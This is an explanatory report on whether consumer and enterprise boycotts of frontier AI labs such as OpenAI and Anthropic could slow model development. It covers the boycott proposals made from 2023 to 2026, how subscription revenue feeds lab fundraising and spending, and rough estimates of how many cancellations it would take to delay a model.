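# Consumer boycotts of frontier AI models as a way to slow AI development: the arguments for and against

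## What is being proposed when people call for a boycott of the newest AI models?

A boycott of frontier AI models is an organised refusal to pay for or use the most capable AI systems on the market. Many people who have proposed one fear what more powerful systems will do, and reason that customers' money and attention help companies build them. Others object to what AI already does to jobs, schools or the environment. Such proposals have circulated since 2023, when OpenAI began charging consumers for its chatbot, ChatGPT. They differ widely in what people would give up and what the boycott is meant to achieve, so people who disagree about whether an AI boycott could work may have different boycotts in mind.

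### Frontier models and how people get them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time, so a frontier model from two years ago is an ordinary one today. Few companies can train them, and those that can are usually called frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). To train a model, a lab runs an enormous amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and keeps adjusting them until the network gives good answers. This takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models. Capability development is the work and spending that make new models more powerful than existing ones.

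Labs usually offer a free tier that limits usage or the choice of models. A subscription of about 20 dollars a month lifts many of those limits, and heavy users can buy more expensive plans. Software uses the same models through an API. A program sends a request, the model returns an answer, and the lab charges by the amount of text sent and returned. Most API users are businesses. These businesses, along with the firms and public bodies that buy AI services for their staff, are the labs' enterprise customers, as opposed to private consumers.

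A person may also use a frontier model without choosing to. Google puts answers from Gemini above its search results, Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its office software, and a shop's help chat may send a customer's question to an AI lab through the lab's API. In these cases, the user has no subscription to cancel.

### Six things a boycotter might do

Someone who claims to be boycotting AI could be doing any of the following.

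| Act | Where the person's money goes | What the person still uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling payment but keeping the free tier | Nowhere | The same lab's models, within the free limits |
| Switching to another lab | To the new lab | The new lab's latest models |
| Using only older models | Often to the same lab | Models that newer ones have superseded |
| Running open-weight models | To whoever supplies the hardware | Models whose makers have published the trained parameters |
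| Using no generative AI | Nowhere | Only what other products contain |
| Organising others to do any of these | Depends on the act | Depends on the act |

In the table, "generative AI" means systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. It includes every frontier model named above and many weaker ones. An open-weight model is one that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run without an account at the lab that trained it.

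A boycott is organised, unlike abstention, which is one person's refusal to buy or use a product whether or not others join. Most of what people have called AI boycotts so far has been individuals publicly announcing their own abstention.

Switching causes the most confusion, because someone who drops ChatGPT and subscribes to Claude has boycotted OpenAI but still pays a company that trains the newest models. It is also unclear whether a boycotter can keep using the free tier. One person who cancelled ChatGPT in 2024 urged others to give up the free version as well, because their conversations might be worth more to OpenAI as data than $20 a month. Another user, who was paying both OpenAI and Anthropic, considered moving to OpenAI's free tier and keeping the Anthropic subscription. Both were responding to the same events, but the second user would still have supplied OpenAI with conversations.

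### Three aims

People also boycott for different ends, and an act that serves one end can be useless for another.

Some people who call for a boycott want to slow capability development. To do that, a boycott must leave frontier labs as a whole with less money to build with or less reason to spend it, so a customer who switches from one lab to a rival does not obviously help.

Others want a company to change a particular policy, such as a contract or the way it treats its safety researchers. They need the company to notice that it is losing customers and to know what would bring them back. It does not hurt their cause if those customers switch to a rival, and it may well add to the pressure, since companies tend to mind losing customers to a competitor.

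Another aim is to avoid complicity in what a lab is doing. Someone who wants this succeeds on the day they cancel, whatever the lab does afterwards. The aim is morally respectable, but a person could achieve it completely without delaying any model.

This report is about whether a boycott can achieve the first aim, slowing frontier development. Campaigns over a particular policy are relevant because they give some idea of how many customers will leave a lab and for how long. The wish to avoid complicity is relevant mainly because people who abstain on principle may keep going after those who wanted quick results have returned.

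### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

The argument over paying for ChatGPT started in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophe from AI. In 2023, just after OpenAI began selling its $20 subscription, members were weighing three reasons for a boycott and three against.

The most direct reason for a boycott was that subscribers were paying perhaps the most advanced AI company in the world to improve its AI, which added a little to the risk they feared. Abstaining might also give people credibility, for example when a friend asks why they decided not to sign up for the new chatbot. The last reason was that there was precedent in other movements. Animal rights campaigners are usually vegetarian or vegan, and some climate campaigners refuse to fly.

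However, one person's payment seemed negligible compared with regulation or alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), and focusing on subscriptions might draw effort away from both. People who gave up the tools would also understand them less well, a real disadvantage for anyone working on AI safety. And a subscriber who became more productive with ChatGPT could donate part of the extra income to safety organisations, perhaps doing more good than the subscription did harm.

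None of the six reasons came with an estimate of its size. Only the point about funding an advanced lab directly concerns the pace of development; credibility and precedent would be reasons to abstain even if OpenAI never noticed. Another point in the discussion was that a boycott makes more sense as part of an activist movement, which AI safety barely had in 2023. Participants disagreed about whether it needed one. One sceptic supposed that a few hundred out of a hundred thousand activists might understand how the campaign was meant to work, and pointed out that even AI policy specialists were unsure what to aim for.

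In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, which then dissolved the superalignment team they had led. The team's job was to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's compute. Other staff with similar worries had already left, and news spread of agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company. In response, several people who feared advanced AI cancelled their subscriptions and announced it, and some urged everyone who shared their beliefs to do the same.

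These subscribers had different reasons for leaving, though OpenAI's billing records would have shown the same cancellation in each case. One had kept paying because well-informed insiders with a similar outlook still worked at OpenAI and evidently did not think it a terrible place, but lost that reassurance when those insiders left and raised the alarm. Another conceded that 20 dollars a month had only a minute chance of contributing to disaster, but thought the possible disaster was large enough for that chance to matter. A third mentioned the end of the superalignment team, but also said that they were not using ChatGPT much and that Claude had just become available in Europe.

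Some of the money from cancelled subscriptions went to other labs. One person calling for cancellations had subscribed to Claude, trusting Anthropic more and promising to leave it too if it fell short. This is coherent as a protest against OpenAI, but it is at best a half measure for slowing frontier development, because Anthropic also trains frontier models. Others kept their ChatGPT subscriptions and proposed offsetting them by donating to AI safety. The reply was that safety projects probably lacked people more than money, and that the scheme resembled eating factory-farmed meat and giving to animal charities.

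The proposal that most closely fits the aim of slowing development came in July 2025 from a user who relied on ChatGPT for research and sympathised with PauseAI, a campaign to halt the training of more powerful systems until they can be made safe. The user proposed continuing to use AI, but only older models, so as not to add to demand for new ones. They asked whether this made sense in principle, for one person or for many, and whether an ordinary person could get enough computing power to do it. People would give up much less this way than by avoiding AI altogether. Whether the boycott would deprive the labs of anything depends on how they earn money from old models and what they do with that money.

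By then people with different complaints were also talking about refusing to use AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called for a boycott of generative AI, and in February 2025 the French philosopher Éric Sadin held a counter-summit in Paris alongside the official international meeting on AI. At the counter-summit, translators, journalists and teachers described what automation was doing to their work. QuitGPT, a campaign against ChatGPT, followed in 2026. An appeal in France then asked consumers to give up more than any of these had.

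The French appeal, published in *Le Monde* on 18 June 2026, called on the public to boycott consumer generative AI as a stopgap until regulation arrived, "without waiting for the legislature to build dykes" (quoted in Clubic, *Près de 150 personnalités appellent au boycott de l'IA générative*, 2026). *Intelectuais franceses denunciam a IA por buscar rebaixar o ser humano* (Araújo, 2026) traced the initiative to Alexandre Basquin, a senator from the north of France, and counted about 150 signatories. They included Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature; three winners of the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize; the comics artist Enki Bilal; and Françoise Nyssen, a former culture minister.

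The signatories' reasons mostly differed from those of the people who cancelled in 2024. *Quand les gauchistes veulent boycotter l'intelligence artificielle !* (Carbon, 2026), a hostile column, listed the loss of millions of jobs, damage to young people's ability to think, and data centres' use of green electricity that other sectors need in order to decarbonise. A later commentary, Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026), put more weight on the use of artists' work without consent and on insecure creative jobs. All of these are harms from existing AI, and a perfectly safe superintelligence would not address them. The appeal therefore did not distinguish between new and old models or between labs. It covered consumer use but not business use.

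Carbon complained that the signatories were applying the precautionary principle, which he considered the greatest brake on innovation. People who want frontier development to slow down would want that effect. But the signatories had not set out to slow development itself, and they might have been satisfied with copyright payments, cleaner power and limits on chatbots for young people, even if the labs kept training models.

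A narrower call followed in November, when several hundred scientists asked French doctoral schools to boycott generative AI in theses, as La Relève et La Peste's *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l'IA générative* (2026) reported. They were concerned about the quality of research, and complained of papers written or reviewed by AI, shaky arguments and declining creativity. Still, they were addressing institutions that set rules for many users at once, a way to influence AI use that the cancellers of 2024 lacked.

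### How far can anyone avoid AI?

Within weeks of the French appeal, Clubic raised a practical objection. It wrote in July that people can still choose never to open ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, but that AI has spread into search engines, office software, customer service, phones and even televisions.

*AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults conducted between 12 and 15 June 2026. According to King's College London's summary of the results, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to, and 42% deliberately limited how much they used it. One respondent, quoted in the King's student newspaper Roar News, wrote, "Although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing."

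The 42% who limited their use of AI are not necessarily ready to boycott it. Limiting use is different from refusing it, and some of them were positive about AI. Their most common reason, chosen by 29%, was concern about privacy, security and compliance, followed by a preference for working the way they already did, at 22%. Someone who keeps medical records out of a chatbot may still be paying for it. The share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI also rose only slowly, from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. Generation Z was more likely than millennials or baby boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit its use.

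The 70% figure also needs care because it covers AI of every kind. A British government survey, *AI skills for life and work*, asked people who had heard of AI which tools they expected to use in the coming year. Three-quarters expected to use predictive text at least once a month and 60% expected to use online recommendations, compared with 38% for generative chatbots, and 34% did not expect to use a chatbot at all. Chatbot use has probably grown since, but people do seem to mean chatbots when they talk about AI. In December 2025 YouGov found that 37% of UK adults reported not using AI in the past twelve months, which is hard to believe of anyone with a smartphone if AI includes tools like predictive text.

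Boycotting frontier models is easier than avoiding all AI. Predictive text, spam filters, map directions and a bank's fraud checks mostly run on small specialised systems, many of them older than ChatGPT, and using them adds next to nothing to the demand for a new frontier model. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026), a syndicated article, lists banking and maps alongside search and email as places where nobody can escape AI. That may make it impossible to avoid AI entirely, but someone who only wants to withhold support from frontier labs can ignore much of the list and focus on products that contain a frontier model, such as an AI-written search summary or a writing assistant in an email program. They can sometimes switch these off or choose another supplier, though an employee whose firm has bought the software may have no say.

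Consumers cannot keep their money away from the labs entirely. One objector noted in 2024 that thousands of people in the supply chains behind ordinary goods have AI subscriptions, so a person who cancels ChatGPT still pays for it in very small amounts when buying groceries.

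## How does a customer's payment help to pay for the next model?

A $20 subscription can contribute to a future model in four ways. The lab can spend the money, use the revenue to attract more investment, count the customer in its usage figures, and train on the customer's conversations. Rough numbers exist for the money, but there is less evidence about the usage figures and conversations.

### Money the lab spends itself

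Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view, because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of that year. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, and $9.7 billion on research and development of future models, about 60 cents. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs alone, but it probably includes researchers' pay, because *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a smaller total for all of the company's compute. Either way, Anthropic spent about four times as much on developing models as on serving customers of its existing ones.

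On those averages, a $240 annual subscription covers about $35 of serving costs and $143 of research. But averages are a poor guide to what Anthropic would do with $240 less. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and had a lot of money in the bank, so losing the payment would most likely reduce its bank balance slightly and leave its research budget unchanged.

OpenAI, by contrast, had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in a single quarter, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Investors cover that loss, and a ChatGPT subscription reduces the amount they have to cover. Whether OpenAI would spend $240 less if customers paid it $240 less depends on whether investors would make up the difference.

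### Money that brings in more money

Customers' payments give a lab money to spend and can also help it attract investment, because investors buy shares partly on the basis of revenue. In 2025 an effective altruist who subscribed to Claude built a simple model of this effect to work out how much a subscriber should donate to AI safety charities to cancel out the harm done by the subscription. Most of the steps apply equally to a boycott.

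The model starts with how much one dollar of revenue adds to a lab's valuation, the total price of its shares. The modeller saw arguments for almost nothing, because investors are betting on future products, and for $36, because Anthropic had just raised money at 36 times its revenue. The modeller chose a middle value of $7, which was typical of startups in 2025. At that rate, a $240 subscription adds 240 × $7 = $1,680 to the lab's valuation.

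Companies of this kind tend to raise capital equal to 5 to 20 per cent of their valuation. For $1,680, that is $84 to $336 of extra capital, so a customer's payment may bring in more from investors than the customer paid. The lab can also spend the $240 itself, which this estimate leaves out.

Next, the modeller compares the extra capital with the whole industry's spending, estimated at $66 billion for 2026. This estimate started from 2025 fundraising ($40 billion at OpenAI, $13 billion at Anthropic and perhaps $10 billion at xAI) and assumed that these three companies made up half of the industry's spending and that the money would last 18 months. Those assumptions give $84 billion, not $66 billion, but the gap is small compared with the other uncertainties. Using the $66 billion figure, the extra capital from one subscription is 1.3 to 5.1 billionths of a year's spending, or what the industry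 spends in 0.04 to 0.16 seconds.

The last input is the cost of cancelling all the harm that AI companies do. The modeller assumed that the AI safety community spends $30 million to $100 million a year and that cancelling the harm would take 10 to 100 times as much. Multiplying this cost by the subscription's share of industry spending gives the donation needed to offset the subscription. The mean result was $0.87 per dollar of subscription and the median was $0.06, or about $209 and $14 a year for a $240 annual subscription.

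A commenter on *Jacob Watts's quick takes* suggested that $10 a year would more than offset a $20 monthly fee. That is about 4 cents per dollar, which is close to the median. The commenter wrote that a more careful version would treat the fee as though the company had found a $20 bill on the ground, with no multiplier for investors. But the commenter also admitted to not having thought about the ratio, so the agreement between the two figures does little to support either.

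### Why the mean is fourteen times the median

The model uses ranges for its uncertain inputs. A program draws a value from each range, multiplies the inputs, and repeats this many times. Usually some draws are high and others low, so the product is modest. Occasionally several are high at once, and the product is very large. A few such results hardly change the median (the middle result), but they can account for most of the mean. If 99 runs out of 100 gave 6 cents and one gave $81, the mean would be 87 cents.

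The real spread is smoother than that. Multiplying several independent uncertain quantities tends to produce a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Its mean divided by its median equals e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, so a ratio of 14.5 implies a σ of about 2.3. Nine in ten results would then lie between roughly a tenth of a cent and $2.70, and about seven in eight would fall below the mean.

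Someone who cares about expected harm should in principle use the mean, as the modeller did. But the mean depends most on the extreme cases, which the modeller knew least about. With a multiple of 7, even the highest stated values of the other inputs give only 21 cents per dollar. The average was 87 cents, so the program must have drawn some multiples far above 7, or some costs of cancelling the harm far above the stated range.

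The modeller admitted having no idea what that cost is, and acknowledged that the assumption that money alone can make AI safe is false. A boycotter who wants to slow development can ignore this input and stop at the subscription's share of industry spending. The multiple of 7 matters more, but it is close to a guess, because the modeller looked only briefly for evidence of how startup funding changes with revenue and found nothing useful.

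### The model with 2026 figures

By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. That month Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Investors were paying about 20 times revenue, nearly three times the model's multiple, and the capital raised was 6.7 per cent of the valuation, near the bottom of the model's range. At these ratios, a $240 subscription adds about $4,800 of valuation and $320 of capital.

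The industry's spending has also far outgrown the estimate. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's third-quarter costs must have been about $23.5 billion, the sum of its $13.5 billion operating loss and about $10 billion in revenue. The revenue figure is inferred from a comparison with Anthropic in 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Together, the two labs were spending at a rate of about $164 billion a year, not counting other companies such as Google and xAI.

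The higher multiple and the higher spending nearly cancel out. A subscription's $320 of capital is about 2 billionths of $164 billion, well inside the original range.

Still, the multiple of 20 is an average, and the model needs the effect of one more dollar of revenue. Much of a lab's valuation reflects products that do not exist yet, and a cancelled subscription may not change anyone's opinion of those. But investors in fast-growing companies watch growth more closely than the level of revenue, so a small shortfall could lower the valuation by more than 20 times its size if it looked like the start of a slowdown. The modeller accepted that growth matters more, but pointed out that in the short run an extra dollar of revenue is also an extra dollar of growth.

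### What investors see

Labs usually report revenue to investors as an annual rate. According to a Reuters columnist quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its metered sales over the last 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscriptions times 12. Cancelling a $20 monthly plan therefore lowers the reported figure by $240 within about a month, when the lab has lost only $20. OpenAI uses a similar method, according to Landymore, combining active subscriptions with a projection from recent usage. A wave of cancellations would quickly lower either company's figure.

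Investors react to revenue figures. In early December 2026, news broke that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed near $50 billion for two months, about a fifth below the company's expectations. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out data-centre capacity, fell 12 per cent in a day, though a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive was also hurting the sector (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Slower growth had a milder effect on Anthropic, whose estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent in response to its third-quarter revenue (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

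Investors seem to be less impressed by the number of users than by revenue. On 2 December OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, a total few internet companies have reached, but 虎嗅网 found investors still doubting its growth. Free users also add to the user count and give OpenAI an audience for advertising, which by then was bringing in $3 billion a year, about 6 per cent of its revenue.

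### Conversations as training data

It is reasonable to suspect that a user's conversations are worth more to OpenAI than the subscription, but hardly anyone has put a value on them. *赛博义父终于扛不住了* (梁, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding product Codex, quotes a former Silicon Valley engineer who thought rivals could copy a product's interface fairly easily but would struggle to copy the model's abilities and usage data. The engineer described a cycle in which people use a product, the company improves it with real data, and the better model attracts more people.

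One anonymous engineer's opinion is weak evidence, and it concerns coding tools, where a lab can often tell whether the model's work succeeded. Everyday conversations may be less useful for training. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so one person's conversations probably duplicate thousands of others. If a lab lets users keep their conversations out of training, a customer can withhold the data without cancelling.

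### Would the lab simply sell more shares?

One critic of abstention argued that a customer's payment makes no difference to research, because the big labs are not short of funds. If OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it would sell a billion dollars' worth of shares. Lost subscriptions might lower the share price slightly, but OpenAI would then sell a few more shares to raise the same sum.

Suppose a lab has a billion shares worth $1,000 each and wants to raise $10 billion by selling 10 million new shares. If a boycott lowers the price to $990, the lab sells about 10.1 million instead, still gets its $10 billion and trains the same model. The existing owners bear the whole loss through what investors call dilution, because each of their shares is now a slightly smaller fraction of the company.

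In the offsetting model, a lab whose valuation falls still sells the same fraction of itself, so it raises less money. In the critic's account, the lab sells a larger fraction to raise the same amount. Two share sales in the autumn of 2026 give some indication of which is closer to the truth.

In September OpenAI was planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion, 梁 reports. By early November it was seeking $20 billion at about $1.25 trillion, and had secured only about $11 billion. The planned stake shrank from 2 per cent of the company to 1.6 per cent, whereas if the critic were right, OpenAI should have sold a bigger stake to reach its $30 billion. Forlini suggests slowing revenue growth as one possible reason for the difficulty, and general nervousness about AI shares must also have contributed.

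Anthropic's sale went well, but it supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at an expected price of $70 to $78. With the number of shares fixed, each extra dollar on the price would bring in another $801 million, so the sale would raise $56 billion at the bottom of the range and $62.5 billion at the top. Investors were keener than that range implied. Anthropic could have sold fewer shares in response, but according to Landymore it raised $81 billion. Both labs raised more when investors were enthusiastic and less when they were not, which roughly matches the model's assumption.

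The critic has a stronger case for doubting that a lab that raises less will also spend less. A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, so even a failed funding round would not have forced it to cancel its next training run. Before the public share sale, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, by Mowshowitz's count.

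Labs can also borrow, or get others to borrow for them. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the programme, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. About $34.5 billion pays for Google-designed AI chips that a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

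Yet the terms of the debt show that lenders care about Anthropic's revenue. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of this protected debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75 per cent interest. Lenders who had no such protection, and who would be repaid last, wanted 8.5 per cent. At that rate, interest on the $24 billion would have cost about $660 million more a year. Epoch AI notes that rising revenue makes investors more confident about financing further building. Falling revenue would presumably make them less confident.

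Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute, with payments running to 2045. 梁 reports that the company cannot cancel about 80 per cent of this, however little its customers use. A drop in subscriptions next month would therefore make it harder for Anthropic to pay for the chips it has already agreed to pay for, but would not release it from those commitments. Anthropic acknowledges that it needs the revenue in its prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted by Kahn).

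The critic's argument is therefore persuasive about the effect of a single subscription on the next model. It is much less persuasive about a large and lasting loss of revenue, which would affect the contracts a lab could sign for models several years away. The critic acknowledged that joining a coalition big enough for the company to notice might be different.

### Customers who cost more than they pay

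Some customers may cost a lab more than they bring in, and losing them would save it money. This is most likely true of free users, because each answer uses compute and only advertising brings in money from them directly.

Heavy users on flat-rate plans can be far more expensive to serve. 梁 writes that OpenAI's $200 monthly plan allowed usage worth about $14,000 at the company's metered prices until 29 September 2026, when OpenAI cut the allowance to about $7,000. A Claude user, jmduke, calculated that tokens used under a subscription would have cost $2,422 at metered prices, but guessed that usage would have been only a third or a quarter as high at those prices.

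Metered prices overstate what the lab itself pays. If OpenAI's serving costs were 15 per cent of its prices, roughly Anthropic's ratio of costs to revenue, $7,000 of usage would cost it about $1,000, still five times the $200 subscription fee. A subscriber would become unprofitable at about $1,400 of usage. The estimate is rough because it applies one company's average to another's heaviest customers, but it suggests that the plan loses money on anyone who comes close to the limit.

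Compute is also scarce. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the prospectus, which describes the market for it as "intensely competitive". When a lab cannot get enough chips, every customer's requests take up capacity that it could use for something else. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Nolan adds that this capacity cost significantly more than compute under multi-year deals, and that the company named it as the main reason it went from a profit to a loss. A lab in that position would gain something from losing its least profitable users, because it could buy less of the expensive compute or use more of what it had for training.

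OpenAI appears to have done something similar on purpose. 梁 argues that OpenAI needed the same chips to develop GPT-6 and to serve its best-paying customers promptly, so it took capacity away from people on cheap plans. In September it reduced their allowances. Around 7 November it closed many accounts that people had bought through resellers in low-price countries or were sharing among friends. 梁 infers this motive from the timing, since OpenAI did not explain the closures. If 梁 is right, a boycott by those same users would also have freed chips for GPT-6 and the best-paying customers.

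In the 2024 discussion, someone asked what the rumour that OpenAI lost money on some requests meant for a boycott. Another participant replied that OpenAI would not serve requests at a loss unless it gained overall, and that a boycotter who thought otherwise was claiming to know the business better than the company did. This is a good answer for users as a group, because a lab may accept losses now to win customers from a rival, collect data or show investors growth, all of which can help to pay for later models.

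It works less well for particular users, because a lab sets a plan's terms but doesn't choose who signs up. A flat fee can be profitable overall while the heaviest subscribers lose the company money, and the account closures suggest that OpenAI was glad to lose some of them. Companies also misjudge what they will gain. In October 2026 the head of Codex promised users either a noticeable improvement or a fresh allowance every day for 28 days, and granted fresh allowances on 14 of those days. In 梁's judgement, the giveaway produced a burst of activity and goodwill but no loyalty, and usage fell once the allowances stopped.

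A boycott by heavy flat-rate users could therefore leave a lab with more compute for its next training run but weaken its case to investors for the one after. Light users are a much clearer loss, because serving them costs the lab very little of their $20 fee. For the same reason, one participant in 2024 recommended that light users switch to the API, where a typical person's chats would cost far less than a subscription. They would keep access to the model and OpenAI would lose most of its margin, although at the time they would have lost features such as PDF uploads and image generation.

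## How large would a boycott have to be to slow development?

To delay OpenAI's and Anthropic's next models by a month, a boycott would need roughly 43 million people to cancel $20 monthly subscriptions and not resubscribe. This estimate converts lost revenue into delay using the two companies' 2026 figures, and assumes that their spending triples every year and that they cut it in proportion to the revenue they lose. The true number could be much lower if the labs are financially fragile, or so high that no consumer boycott could reach it.

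### What the labs earn and spend

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Together that makes $118 billion a year, but the total is a little rough because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

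OpenAI now earns about as much from organisations as from individuals. On 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, said that enterprise customers brought in more than half of its revenue (吕, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, 2026). Six days later its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the split was even and that enterprise revenue had doubled in a single quarter (东方财富网, *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍*, 2026). If she was right, consumers' share had been above 60 per cent three months before.

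Anthropic depends on consumers much less. Metered usage, most of it by businesses, supplied 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). The rest came mainly from subscriptions, some of which businesses also pay for. If every consumer left both companies, OpenAI would lose about half of its revenue and Anthropic at most about a fifth. A boycott by consumers alone could therefore withhold at most around a third of the $118 billion.

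Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the second quarter alone cost $5.6 billion. Even if spending stayed at the second-quarter rate, the full-year bill would be about $20 billion, and the rush for short-term compute in the third quarter must have pushed it higher.

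OpenAI is a private company and publishes no comparable accounts. TechnoEdge's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) gives a smaller third-quarter operating loss than Landymore, $10.9 billion, so OpenAI's costs that quarter may have been closer to $21 billion than to $23.5 billion. OpenAI has also committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade, according to 박's *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (2026). That averages more than $180 billion a year, over three times its current revenue.

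Google is less exposed than either company because it can fund Gemini from its other businesses, including one of the world's largest advertising businesses. Someone who cancels a Gemini subscription but keeps using Google's search engine still helps fund Gemini. Google also earns money from its rivals' customers. It owns a stake in Anthropic and resells Claude through its cloud service (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), and Anthropic has agreed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. A boycott would threaten Google's AI budget only if it reduced advertising revenue, which would require people to give up search and YouTube or advertisers to leave. Google's shareholders might object to spending on a chatbot that nobody wanted, but Google could ignore them for longer than OpenAI could.

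### How much revenue would a boycott withhold?

The share of revenue that a boycott withholds is the number of real cancellations times the annual price, divided by the company's annual revenue:

share withheld = (cancellations × price) / revenue

Only cancellations by paying customers who would otherwise have kept paying reduce a company's revenue. Participants in a campaign such as QuitGPT may also include free users, people who sign a pledge and forget about it, and people who were about to cancel anyway, so multiplying the number of participants by the price of a subscription could overstate the lost revenue.

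At $240 a year, the formula gives these results:

| Real cancellations | Revenue withheld per year | Share if all leave OpenAI | Share if all leave Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $24 million | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 1 million | $240 million | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 10 million | $2.4 billion | 4.8% | 3.5% |

The $240 price seems about right for OpenAI. Its consumer revenue is roughly $25 billion a year if the half-and-half split is correct and counts advertising as consumer revenue. Subtracting the $3 billion from advertising leaves about $22 billion, or $220 for each of its 100 million paying users.

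Ten million cancellations would be a tenth of ChatGPT's paying users and more than the number of Americans who were paying for AI in the spring. About 2.9 per cent of US consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026 (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*), which is fewer than eight million people if the rate holds for all adults.

The labs' growth has made each cancellation a much smaller share of their revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, and 16,000 cancellations would have withheld 1 per cent of it. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, withholding 1 per cent would take 2.8 million cancellations. A boycott of a company like Anthropic that began in 2024 would therefore have had to grow more than a hundredfold to keep withholding the same share.

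### One large enterprise contract

About 250 enterprise customers each paid Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September 2026. If one that paid exactly $10 million left, Anthropic would lose as much revenue as if 41,667 people cancelled $240 subscriptions, but the loss would be only 0.015 per cent of its revenue.

Together, those 250 customers paid at least $2.5 billion, which is about 7 per cent of Anthropic's revenue over the year and the same amount as 10.4 million subscribers would have paid. The real total is probably much higher, because $10 million is the minimum for getting onto the list. Persuading a few hundred organisations to leave could therefore matter as much as persuading ten million individuals. Employees, students or shareholders might have some influence over an organisation's decision, but a business that has built its software around Claude would lose more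 by leaving than a casual user would.

An organisation could also withhold a lot of money by refusing to expand its use. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September 2026, which means that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, paying about nine times as much. At that rate, a customer that had paid $1 million a year would now pay $9 million. If it had kept its spending flat, it would have withheld $8 million a year without cancelling anything.

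Business customers turn down models they dislike. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, attracted 5.9 per cent of API spending, compared with 23.9 per cent for GPT-6 at the same stage, according to 虎嗅网. Customers were judging the product, so these figures are little evidence of whether they would leave on principle, but the figures show how quickly customers can move their spending.

### Turning lost revenue into lost time

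Suppose that a lab's spending grows by a factor g every year and that a boycott cuts it by a share s. At any given date the lab then spends only 1 − s times what it would have spent. It still reaches every level of spending, but later, once growth has made up the missing share. If this takes d years, then g^d × (1 − s) = 1, and so

d = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A simple case is a lab that doubles its spending every year. If a boycott halves its spending, the lab needs exactly one year of growth to get back to where it would have been.

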